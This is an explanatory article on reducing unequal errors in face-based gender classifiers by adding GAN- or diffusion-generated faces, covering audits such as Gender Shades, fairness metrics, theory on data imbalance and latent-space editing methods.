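# Balancing gender classifiers with generated faces, and what happens when the faces differ from real ones

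## Gender classifiers and their unequal errors

A gender classifier is a program that labels a photograph of a face as "man" or "woman". It learns to do this from a large collection of labelled photographs. Such programs make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, partly because those groups have few photographs in the training data. One remedy is to create the missing faces with an image generator and add them to the training data. But generated faces differ from real ones, and a classifier trained on them can lose accuracy on real photographs, often on the same groups that had too few images.

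Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, describe a typical gender classifier. They took MobileNetV2, a neural network that had already learned general visual features from the ImageNet photo collection, and left it unchanged. They then added a small new network that takes those features and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the new network to move the number toward one end for women's faces and toward the other for men's. The classifier labels each face according to which side of a cut-off its number falls on.

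Face analysis is used in border control, photo tagging, driver monitoring and targeted advertising, where gender is often a first filter that shapes later decisions. Krishnan (2025), in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, also lists surveillance and image search, and notes that some systems combine a gender estimate with face recognition to identify people more reliably. Researchers use gender classifiers too. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight image generators, used one to label the generated faces, after checking that it classified gender correctly for 97% of a set of real portraits.

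Gender classifiers make predictions from appearance, and the labels used to train them record how a person looked to someone else. AWS's *Gender*, a documentation page for Amazon's face-analysis service Rekognition, warns that a prediction doesn't indicate a person's gender identity, and that a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be classified as female. For FairFace, a standard dataset, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labeled the faces, and according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the curators rechecked by hand the faces on which the workers and a model disagreed. "Accuracy" in this field therefore means agreement with annotators, who use a two-class scheme that has itself drawn objections.

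Three collections recur throughout the research. CelebA holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as blond hair. UTKFace, which *FairLens* (2026) describes, holds more than 20,000 cropped faces with labels for age, gender and race. FairFace holds 108,501 images from Flickr, which Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, selected for an even spread over seven race groups. (The name FairFace also refers to a classifier trained on that collection.)

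### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made unequal errors widely known, is now mostly of historical interest. It tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in the spring of 2017. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one existing test set and 7.4% in the other, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the study grouped the three lighter types into one class and the three darker types into another. It based gender labels on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance in the photograph.

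| Error rate (%) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. A buyer who saw only the last column would not have known this.

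The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of wrong answers among all faces the classifier labelled female. But its totals fit the share of women's faces that the classifier got wrong, and the columns for predictive value and true positive rate appear to be swapped. This matters when comparing these numbers with later work.

Photo quality is unlikely to be the main cause of the unequal errors. Portraits from some African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting than the Nordic ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where image quality was high and skin types were mixed. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. This result doesn't show what the cause was, and none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru added that skin colour itself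 might not be responsible, since it may correlate with face shapes or styles of presentation that the training photographs lacked.

In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) credit the audit with prompting vendors to improve their commercial services. The audit's error rates therefore describe products from 2017, not those on sale today.

### Vision-language models in 2026

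General vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, now do much of the same work. A one-line prompt is enough to have them classify gender, so nobody has to build a separate classifier.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, put nine open models through such a test. They drew 1,988 faces from FairFace, 142 for each pairing of race and gender, and asked for a single word, "male" or "female". Each model saw every face twice, once in a tight crop and once in a loose crop that kept some of the surroundings. Three of the models write their answers word by word in the usual way. The other six start from a masked answer and fill it in over several steps, a method known as diffusion. (They produce text, and have no connection with the image generators discussed below.)

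| Model | Women, tight crop (%) | Men, tight crop (%) | Gap, tight crop | Gap, loose crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.8 | 97.5 | −2.7 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.7 | 91.5 | +3.2 | +3.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.1 | 94.1 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Dream-VL | 92.8 | 95.4 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| Dimple | 95.7 | 88.7 | +6.9 | +3.3 |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | 90.4 | 80.2 | +10.3 | +3.7 |
| LaViDa-Dream | 96.7 | 83.2 | +13.5 | +5.8 |
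| LLaDA-V | 73.1 | 94.0 | −20.8 | +2.5 |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 68.5 | 91.9 | −23.3 | +0.1 |

The gap is women's accuracy minus men's, in percentage points. With 994 faces of each gender, chance can move it by a point or two, so the tight-crop gaps in the first four rows could be chance. The larger gaps are real and go in both directions. In 2017 all three commercial products did worse on women, whereas here four of the nine models did worse on men in the tight crop. Most of the disparity disappears when the crop includes more of the picture. LLaDA-V's accuracy on women rose from 73.1% to 97.0%, presumably because hair and clothing came into view. This improvement is fragile because it depends on people dressing in ways the model associates with their gender.

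The paper does not break gender accuracy down by race, so the results don't show whether gender accuracy is still lowest for Black women. Its accuracy figures for each race come from a separate question in which the models had to name the person's race. The best overall score on that question was 69.3%, and some models scored close to zero on Latino and Southeast Asian faces. The models are also fairly small, most with around seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

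In a smaller test, *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) showed stills of people from a video collection to one commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three open models. All four identified gender correctly at least 93% of the time for both men and women. Three did better on men by roughly three to five points, but with only 120 samples per gender, that gap is four to six people. On a second collection, Gemini did slightly better on women, while Microsoft's Phi-4 was right on just 55% of women and 42.5% of men, about what guessing would give.

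*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (January 2026) compared the accuracy of three freely available classifiers by race and gender, using faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two of them, InsightFace and DeepFace, did worst on Black women, with accuracy between 32.5% and 58.5% on neutral faces. The third, FairFace, stayed at 95.5% or above for women of every race. All three classified the same images, so poor images can hardly be the whole explanation. Some tools that people still use show the old pattern of doing worst on Black women, but FairFace's results show that it is avoidable.

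### Gender as the answer, gender as the distraction

Research on balancing face data mixes two tasks that are easy to confuse. In one, gender is the *target label*, which the classifier has to predict. In the other, the classifier predicts something else, and gender is the *bias attribute*, a property correlated with the target in the training data. The standard example is hair colour in CelebA. Most blond people in that dataset are women, so a classifier for blond hair can rely heavily on detecting women, and it then fails on blond men.

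*FineFACE* (2024) tests a gender classifier across race and gender and, in a separate experiment, tests classifiers for 13 other attributes, from eyeglasses to smiling, across gender alone. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also uses gender both as a target and as a bias attribute. Gender is the target in its UTKFace experiment, with age as the bias attribute, and the bias attribute in its CelebA experiment, where the target is blond hair.

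Evidence from the hair-colour task bears only indirectly on gender classifiers. In both tasks, a classifier can learn a shortcut that works for most of the training images, and a method that prevents one shortcut may well prevent another. But a generated picture of a blond man helps a hair-colour classifier as long as the hair is clearly blond, even if the face is a little off. A gender classifier learns from the face itself, so it also learns any oddity in how the generator draws men or women. Because CelebA's blond-hair task is a popular benchmark, a good deal of the encouraging evidence is indirect.

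### How researchers measure the inequality

A *group* is the set of all images that share one target label and one bias attribute. With two genders and two age classes there are four. Take an invented gender classifier with the following record:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 5,400 | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Girls | 600 | 100 | 85 | 85% |
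| Boys | 3,600 | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Adult men | 400 | 100 | 70 | 70% |

In this training set, most females are adults and most males are children. The *bias ratio* is the share of training images that follow this pairing, which here is (5,400 + 3,600) / 10,000, or 90%. Basu and colleagues deliberately cut UTKFace down to this ratio, leaving 103 adult men and 5,730 adult women.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, here 70% for adult men. *Average group accuracy* counts each group equally, whatever its size, so here it is (98 + 85 + 95 + 70) / 4 = 87%. Ordinary accuracy over the whole test is higher, 930 out of 1,000 or 93%, because the classifier is more accurate on the large groups.

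Published tables do not always distinguish these last two. For a hair-colour classifier with no correction for groups, Basu and colleagues give a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% and an average group accuracy of 94.9%. The average cannot count the four groups equally, because it would then be only 87% even if the classifier were perfect on the other three. It probably weights groups by size, so a method that scores below 94.9% is not necessarily less accurate.

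The *Equal Opportunity gap* is the difference between two populations in the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, so it depends on which label counts as "positive". If the positive label is "woman", the classifier finds 98% of female adults and 85% of female children, a gap of 13 points. If it is "man", the classifier finds 70% of male adults and 95% of male children, a gap of 25 points. A single figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the positive label is stated.

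Before building BalancedFace, a more even dataset of real photographs, Bahiru and colleagues tested a gender classifier trained on UTKFace. It correctly identified 83% of white women but only 55% of Black women, a gap of 28 points. Among men, it did better on Black faces, correctly identifying 92.5% of Black men and 80.1% of white men. Comparing both genders suggests that the classifier tends to label Black faces male, rather than being less accurate on Black faces in general.

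### Two kinds of image generator

The older way to produce missing faces is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. Training uses the discriminator's verdicts to adjust the generator until the two kinds of image are hard to tell apart. The space of all the number lists the generator can start from is its *latent space*, and nearby points in it give similar faces. McDuff and colleagues fed their generator 100 random numbers plus a code for the race and gender they wanted, and trained it in stages from 4 × 4 pixels up to 128 × 128. They wanted faces for testing commercial classifiers rather than for training new ones, but the same method works for both. They also noted that a GAN can produce a man when the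 code specifies a woman, a problem that matters even more in training. People therefore have to check the output before relying on its labels.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to predict what to remove. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt so that the result matches the description. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example in this literature. Basu and colleagues could use it to generate faces for any of their UTKFace groups by filling in a template with a gender and an age class, without first training a generator. But Stable Diffusion was trained on different pictures from those in the classifier's dataset, so the faces it generates for "male adult" may not look like the adult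 men in UTKFace.

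## How unbalanced data causes unequal errors, and what balancing changes

Suppose for now that an image generator is perfect, so that a generated photograph of an adult man is as useful as another real one from the same source. Adding images then changes only the proportions of the training set. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses how those proportions affect a classifier and when changing them makes it fairer.

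The analysis has two populations, A and B, and two labels, giving four groups. The classifier receives only the face, not the person's population. It estimates the probability that the face is a woman's and answers "woman" if this is at least 50%. With "woman" as the positive label, the Equal Opportunity gap is the difference between the share of A's women and the share of B's women that the classifier correctly labels.

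A well-trained classifier's probabilities reflect the proportions in its training set. If only 30% of the training photographs with a certain kind of face are of women, it labels that kind of face "man". Adding more photographs in the same proportions won't change this, so imbalance can cause errors even in a very large dataset.

### Prevalence imbalance

*Prevalence imbalance* means that women make up a smaller share of one population than of the other. If women are 50% of population A and 20% of population B, the odds of being a woman are 1 to 1 in A and 1 to 4 in B, so the odds ratio (OR) is 4. Ma and colleagues compare a classifier trained on such data with one trained after adding women to B until they make up 50% there too. If B started with 200 women and 800 men, this quadruples the number of women to 800.

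The effect on a particular kind of face depends on which women have it. Let w be the share of them who come from B. Quadrupling B's women multiplies the number of women with this face by (1 − w) + 4w, or 1 + 3w, while the number of men stays the same. The odds that the face is a woman's rise by that factor, so the logarithm of the odds rises by

log(1 + (OR − 1) × w).

With w = 0.5, the shift is log 2.5, or 0.92. A face with a 30% chance of being a woman's has odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 2.5 gives 1.07, a chance of about 52%, so the classifier's answer changes from "man" to "woman".

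| B's share of the women with this face (w) | Odds multiply by | Shift in log-odds | A 30% chance of "woman" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.56 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 1.18 | 58% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 63% |

The shift is never negative, so adding B's women can only change answers from "man" to "woman". The classifier correctly labels more women, possibly in both populations, and mislabels more men. The gap narrows only if accuracy rises more for B's women than for A's.

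The theorem on prevalence imbalance therefore requires three conditions. B's women must be more common among the women just below the cut-off than among women in general, and enough women must fall in that zone for the shift to matter. Balancing must also not reverse the gap, so the classifier must still identify at least as large a share of A's women as of B's afterwards. Under these conditions, the original gap has a minimum size that grows with the difference in prevalence, and balancing removes at least that much of the gap. A developer can't check the conditions from group sizes alone, because they depend on where faces fall relative to the cut-off.

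Ma and colleagues also simulated the effect with made-up data that had 15 numerical features and a simple classifier, logistic regression. Each population had 3,000 training examples, and they reduced the positives in B from 1,500 to 30. The Equal Opportunity gap grew at first but shrank when B had very few positives, because the classifier was then missing positives in both populations. A small gap can therefore mean that the classifier does badly on both populations, which is a reason to report worst-group accuracy as well.

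### Group-size imbalance

*Group-size imbalance* means that one population is much smaller than the other in the training set. It can cause a gap in error rates even when women are equally common in both populations, if the same facial features are related to gender differently in each.

A certain kind of face might be equally common in A and B, but 30% of the people who have it in A are women, compared with 80% in B. If B supplies a tenth of the training photographs, women make up 35% of the people with this face (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%), so the classifier labels it "man". That label is wrong for 80% of the people in B who have this face. If B supplies half of the photographs, the share of women rises to 55% and the classifier labels the face "woman".

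Enlarging B raises the odds of "woman" for exactly those faces that are more likely to be a woman's in B than in A. Ma and colleagues prove that the gap grows at least in proportion to how far A's share of the data exceeds one half. The proof requires that all faces just below the cut-off are more likely to be a woman's in B than in A, and that the conditions on prevalence imbalance also hold there.

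Correcting one kind of imbalance can worsen the effects of the other. If women are also scarce in B, adding photographs from B in the existing proportions adds mostly men, which can make the classifier less accurate for B's women. This may happen when a developer collects "more Black faces" without checking how many are women.

In a second simulation, the training set stayed at 6,000 examples while B shrank from 3,000 to 60. The gap generally widened, but overall performance hardly changed, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The UTKFace classifier of Bahiru and colleagues tended to label Black faces male, which is the kind of error this mechanism produces. Other causes could produce the same pattern, though, and nobody has tested whether the classifier meets the theorem's conditions.

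### Full balancing on UTKFace

Full balancing adds images until every group is as large as the largest, which removes both kinds of imbalance and any difference between the total numbers of men and women. The UTKFace training set that Basu and colleagues cut down to a 90% bias ratio shows how many generated images this can require.

| Group | Real images | Images to add | Generated share afterwards |
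|---|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 5,730 | 0 | 0% |
| Boys | 934 | 4,796 | 84% |
| Girls | 636 | 5,094 | 89% |
| Adult men | 103 | 5,627 | 98% |
| All | 7,403 | 15,517 | 68% |

More than two thirds of the final training set would be generated, with about 55 generated faces of adult men for every real one. Any flaws in the generated faces would therefore most affect what the classifier learns about adult men.

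The theorem under which full balancing narrows the gap doesn't apply to this dataset. It requires positives to be at most half of each population. That condition fails if "woman" is the positive label, because women are 98% of the adults, and also if "man" is, because boys are 59% of the children. The theorem also requires the population with the higher share of positives to contain more than half of the negatives, but that population contains about 10% of them whichever gender is positive. These conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so full balancing may still help on UTKFace, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

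Basu and colleagues ran something close to that experiment as a side test. They mixed real and generated images so that all groups were the same size, then trained on the mix in a single stage. Worst-group accuracy on UTKFace was 70.4%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training on the real images alone. The generated images weren't perfect, so the result is little evidence for or against the theory, but it shows that equal group sizes don't guarantee better worst-group accuracy in practice.

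### Why equal numbers need not be best

Even with perfect generated images, a gap in error rates can remain after full balancing, because balancing equalises the sizes of the groups without changing the faces in them. If women in group B resemble men more closely in the features the classifier relies on, it will keep misclassifying more of them, and the gap will level off above zero as more data is added.

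A classifier's performance on some populations also hardly depends on their share of the training data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of training examples fixed and varied one population's share from 0% to 100%. It used datasets of chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments, and divided each by attributes such as age, sex or type of image. On the X-rays, the classifier did as well on older patients when trained on none of them as when trained only on them. On the skin photographs, leaving out one of the source collections lowered accuracy on that collection by almost 10%.

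Populations tended to respond more to balancing when the pre-trained network represented their images differently from another population's images with the same label. Neither scarcity in the original data nor low initial accuracy predicted which populations would respond. If two populations' representations overlap, the classifier can learn what it needs for one from examples of the other. In two large radiology models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by camera view or procedure raised accuracy by about three points.

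These were mostly medical tasks, and a gender classifier may behave differently. It relies on facial features that vary with age and race, so its populations could be further apart. If the classifier uses a frozen pre-trained network, as Bahiru and colleagues' does, a developer could measure the separation in that network before generating any faces. Alloula and colleagues only redistributed a fixed number of examples, so their results don't directly show what happens when a training set grows.

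#### Choosing the amounts by search

Ma and colleagues propose to find the best allocation by trial. Their procedure, Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), starts with no added examples and works as follows:

1. Divide the real data into parts, and hold each part out in turn for checking. Fit the generators on the rest.
2. Try changing the amount added to one group, for instance by a fifth of the size of the largest group. Train a classifier on each version.
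3. Measure the gap and the error rate on the held-out real examples. Discard any version whose error rate exceeds that of the unaugmented classifier by more than a set tolerance.
4. Keep the version with the smallest gap, if the improvement is large enough, and repeat from there. A later step may reduce an earlier addition, but never removes real examples.
5. When no single change helps, search nearby combinations that change several groups together. Stop if none of them helps either.

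In the main simulation, group A had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives, and group B had 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives. The added examples came from SMOTE, which creates each new example part-way between a real one and a similar one, or from ADASYN, a variant that creates more examples where classification is difficult. Reweighting makes each existing example from a small group count for more, without adding new ones.

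| Training data | Equal Opportunity gap (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.0 | 61.9 |
| Full balancing, reweighting | 23.6 | 73.5 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6 |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 20.6 | 75.8 |
| ACASA, reweighting | 16.7 | 73.1 |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3 |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 15.3 | 75.2 |

The gap was a quarter to a third smaller with ACASA than with full balancing, but it was still substantial. Accuracy fell by less than one point.

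The test on real data used COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with men and women as the two populations. Full balancing narrowed the gap with reweighting, SMOTE and a small diffusion model, and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. When Ma and colleagues then chose separate cut-offs for men and women to meet a fairness limit, full balancing sometimes predicted less well than no balancing, while ACASA did better than both.

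Neither test involved images, and moving the procedure to faces would be hard. Each candidate allocation requires training new classifiers, which takes little compute for logistic regression but a lot for a deep network. Checking each allocation also requires real examples from the smallest group. With 103 adult men and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 points, whereas the simulation accepted steps for an improvement of 0.3 points. Testing all allocations on the same men removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to detect such small improvements.

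The search also depends on which gender is the positive label. If it is "woman", errors on adult men count only towards the accuracy limit. To help adult men, a developer would have to make "man" the positive label or change the search to target worst-group accuracy.

### When the people served are not balanced

Training on balanced data makes a classifier treat men and women as equally common, which lowers its accuracy where they aren't. For example, if a haulage firm has 900 male and 100 female drivers, and 20% of women and 10% of men have a certain kind of face, then 20 women and 90 men at the firm have it. In a balanced training set, two thirds of the people with this face are women, so the classifier labels everyone with it as a woman and gets the firm's 90 men wrong. A classifier trained on the firm's own proportions would label them all as men and get only the 20 women wrong.

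Balancing therefore lowers accuracy over all drivers by 7 points. It raises accuracy on women by 20 points and lowers it on men by 10, so the average of the two rises by 5. Both measures are legitimate, but the balanced classifier does better only when women and men count equally. Ma and colleagues prove that, for perfect images, the fully balanced set gives the best possible classifier when all four groups count equally, but they don't prove this for the population's real mix. Their simulation tested on equal numbers from every group, which suits balancing, while the COMPAS test kept the real proportions.

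Balancing can correct a mistake or create one, depending on where the imbalance came from. Ma and colleagues distinguish a population that is itself unbalanced, like the drivers, from a sample that misrepresents its population. The version of UTKFace with 103 adult men is clearly a misrepresentative sample, because Basu and colleagues made adult men scarce on purpose. But full balancing wouldn't make the proportions realistic. The dataset defines a child as someone aged ten or younger, so half of the balanced training set would show children that young, and hardly any population that a gender classifier would serve has so many. A better target would have equal numbers of males and females in each age class and far more adults than children.

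### Generating, duplicating and reweighting

A developer can balance the proportions in UTKFace without generating faces, either by using each adult man's photograph about 56 times or by weighting errors on it 56 times as heavily as errors on an adult woman's. Group-DRO is a related method that keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest loss. With unlimited data, duplication, reweighting and perfect generation would all produce the same classifier.

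New faces help more than repeated ones when data is scarce. A large neural network can memorise 103 photographs, and repeating them only makes that easier, whereas new faces add some of the variation they lack. In the simulation, full balancing by reweighting raised accuracy by 11.6 points and SMOTE raised it by 13.7, so changing the proportions alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement in accuracy. It accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in the gap. An experiment that compares generated images only with an unbalanced training set will therefore overstate the generator's contribution, because it includes gains that reweighting would have produced without new images.

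Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, reach a stricter conclusion for measures that don't depend on a fixed cut-off, such as how reliably a classifier gives women higher scores than men. If the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, added examples can only reduce the chance variation that comes from a small sample, and the generator's errors may worsen performance. A classifier too simple for the task can gain more, because the new proportions change which examples it fits well at the expense of others.

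Real data remains better than generated data where it exists. In *Synthetic Oversampling*, Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2024) added 400 to 3,600 generated examples per group. The classifier's loss kept falling as they added more, but it stayed above the loss of a classifier trained on all the original data.

### Where a generator's new information comes from

Generated faces can help more than reweighting only if they contain something useful that the classifier couldn't easily have learned from the real photographs. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *bootstrapped augmentation* from *external augmentation*. In bootstrapped augmentation, the generator learns from the same dataset as the classifier. This can smooth the classifier's decision boundary, but it adds no information about the people the classifier will be used on, and the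 studies cited in the paper found at most modest gains over duplicating examples or using SMOTE. In external augmentation, the generator has also learned from another dataset, so the generated faces can add information from that dataset.

A GAN trained only on the reduced UTKFace set is a bootstrapped generator. It might combine what it learns about male faces from the boys with what it learns about adult faces from the women, but it has just 103 examples of adult men. Stable Diffusion is an external source because it learned from other pictures.

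Generating more images from one source doesn't overcome this limit. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Basu and colleagues varied the number of generated images from 5,000 to 20,000 and saw no clear change in accuracy. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 87.8% and 89.3%.

#### The medical-imaging case

Kulynych and colleagues' example of successful augmentation is *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024). Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, then added the generated images to the training data of diagnostic classifiers. For each diagnosis, they generated equal numbers of images for each value of an attribute such as sex, but kept each disease as common as before. In the generated images, the groups are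 therefore the same size and have the same disease rates, and rare diseases remain rare.

The largest gains came on skin photographs. In one test, the training set had at most 100 labelled images from the underrepresented sex. On an Australian dataset it had not trained on, the classifier trained with generated images detected 63.5% more of the high-risk cases than a baseline trained without them, and the gap between the sexes was 7.5 times smaller. Plain oversampling narrowed the gap only slightly.

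However, the comparison with oversampling was uneven, because the generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia that the oversampled classifier never received. The sex that was scarce in training was also the more common one in the Australian test, so any improvement for it weighed heavily in the overall result. The result is good evidence that unlabelled images from the place where a classifier will be used are valuable, but weaker evidence that generating faces is the best way to use them.

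External information explains the X-ray results less well. Ktena and colleagues trained the generator on the same X-ray collection as the classifier, plus some images whose diagnoses were too uncertain to use for the classifier. They then tested the classifier on a second collection, which they hadn't used to train the generator. Performance on that collection still rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6%. Ktena and colleagues regard their method as a form of regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. Bootstrapped augmentation may therefore be more useful for images than Kulynych and colleagues suggest. However, the X-ray comparison plotted by Ktena and colleagues doesn't include an oversampled classifier, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain required a generator.

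Both papers require testing with real data from the population that the classifier will serve. This is difficult because developers usually generate images when they lack such data. Kulynych and colleagues think it can be done when a developer has a few hundred real examples, which are too few for training but enough for a test. When there are only 103 adult men, setting photographs aside for testing leaves fewer for training the generator and the classifier.

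## Producing the missing faces with GANs

The first methods for filling gaps in face datasets, from about 2021 to 2023, used GANs. A GAN tends to reproduce the proportions of the photographs it learned from, so it doesn't fix an unbalanced dataset on its own. Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*, drew 10,000 random faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator. More than 6,500 of them were white, 171 African and 26 Indian.

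To get the missing faces, a developer has to choose the generator's starting points. Many features change fairly steadily along a straight line through the latent space, so moving the starting point in one direction might make a face older, and moving it in another might add glasses. Researchers call this latent-space editing. The main difficulty is that features often found together in the training photographs also tend to change together. If most people with glasses in those photographs are men, adding glasses may also make the face look more masculine.

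### Flipping gender and keeping the target label

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021), in *Fair Attribute Classification Through Latent Space De-Biasing*, dealt with this by generating faces in pairs that share a target label but differ in the bias attribute. Gender is the bias attribute in their main experiments, so the results bear only indirectly on gender classifiers. For a classifier that detects glasses, the method works like this:

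1. Train a GAN on the real photographs.
2. Generate a sample of faces, and label each one for glasses and gender with classifiers trained on the same photographs.
3. Fit two flat boundaries in the latent space, one between faces with and without glasses and one between men and women.
4. Pick a random point z. Compute a second point z′ that lies equally far on the other side of the gender boundary but has the same position relative to the glasses boundary.
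5. Generate a face from each point, give both the same label for glasses, and add them to the real photographs for training.

A direction w of length 1 and a number b, the intercept, define each boundary. The score w·z + b is then the distance from z to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. With w_t and b_t for the target label and w_g and b_g for gender, the formula is

z′ = z − 2 × [(w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − (w_g·w_t)²)] × (w_g − (w_g·w_t) w_t).

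The last bracket is the gender direction minus its component along the target direction, so moving along it leaves the target score unchanged. Adding this vector once changes the gender score by 1 − (w_g·w_t)², so the formula divides by that amount. The factor of 2 moves the point across the gender boundary to the same distance on the other side.

Take a latent space with only two dimensions, with w_t = (1, 0), w_g = (0.6, 0.8), both intercepts zero and z = (1, 1). The target score is 1 and the gender score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The two directions overlap by w_g·w_t = 0.6, so the divisor is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and the last bracket is (0, 0.8). The result is

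z′ = (1, 1) − 2 × (1.4 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (1, −2.5).

The target score is still 1, and the gender score is now 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. Moving straight along the gender direction instead would have led to (−0.68, −1.24), which also flips the gender score, but the target score falls to −0.68 and the glasses disappear.

The correction makes the point move farther, 3.5 in the example compared with 2.8 without it. If the two directions overlapped by 0.95 instead of 0.6, a face with the same gender score would have to move about 9. Long moves end in parts of the latent space that random sampling rarely reaches, so the generator has had little training there. This may be one reason the method failed when the target label was very strongly correlated with gender, which is when balancing matters most. The generator would also have had few real examples of the rare combination to learn from.

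Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the method on 26 of CelebA's attributes and generated 160,000 pairs, or 320,000 images, more than CelebA itself contains. On average, the Equal Opportunity gap between men and women narrowed, while average precision fell slightly. Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks images with the attribute above images without it, and doesn't depend on a cut-off. The fall is consistent with Ma, Lyu and Zhang's theory of such measures. Mixing the pairs with unbalanced real photographs also risks source bias, because the rarer combinations of gender and attribute then come mostly from the generator.

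#### Where the labels come from

The boundaries depend on classifiers trained on the same unbalanced data that the method is supposed to correct. Li and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *CAT*, point out that any bias in those classifiers passes into the labels of the generated images. If the glasses classifier often misses glasses on women, the glasses boundary will be in the wrong place for women, and some generated images of women will be mislabeled.

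Their alternative starts with a small set of hand-labelled generated faces. For each attribute, it finds positions in the list of latent numbers where all faces with the attribute have similar values, or where those faces all differ clearly from faces without it. It then copies those values into new random lists and labels the resulting faces as having the attribute. This removes the biased classifier, but the procedure doesn't check that each new face shows the attribute.

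Li and Abd-Almageed also applied their method to gender classification, which they call sex classification. The classifier was about as accurate as one trained on the original photographs, and fairer. To make matching male and female faces, they changed several "femininity/masculinity attributes" at once. A classifier trained on such pairs may rely more on conventional signs of gender, and so do worse on people who don't show them.

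The formula for z′ can also be used for a gender classifier if the attributes swap roles, with gender as the target label and age as the bias attribute. In the reduced UTKFace set, each generated boy would then have an adult male counterpart. But a mistake in the gender boundary would put wrong gender labels directly into the training data. The classifiers that label the generated faces would also be least reliable for adult men, the group that needs the most images.

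### Training on a face and its variants

In *Deep Generative Views to Mitigate Gender Classification Bias Across Gender-Race Groups*, Ramachandran and Rattani (2022) train a gender classifier on every training photograph and generated variants of it, instead of adding faces to the smaller groups. The classifier is trained to represent a face and its variants in nearly the same way, so that small changes in the face shouldn't affect its answer.

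They used FairFace both to train the classifier and to adapt a StyleGAN2 generator already trained on another face collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ. An encoder, a network that does the reverse of the generator, finds the latent point that best reproduces each photograph. Another algorithm, SeFa, analyses the generator's weights to find the latent directions that change the image most. Moving random distances along these directions gave 56 variants of each photograph, and a face detector removed any that no longer looked like a face. Nobody has to label the variants, since the method assumes that each has the same gender as the original. But nothing enforces this, because the directions are unlabelled and one of them could change gender.

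During training, the classifier receives each photograph with up to seven of its variants. The quantity to minimise is

classification error on the photograph + α × total distance between the photograph's representation and those of its variants,

with α set to 2. Because the comparison is slow, the final version makes it only on every second batch of photographs.

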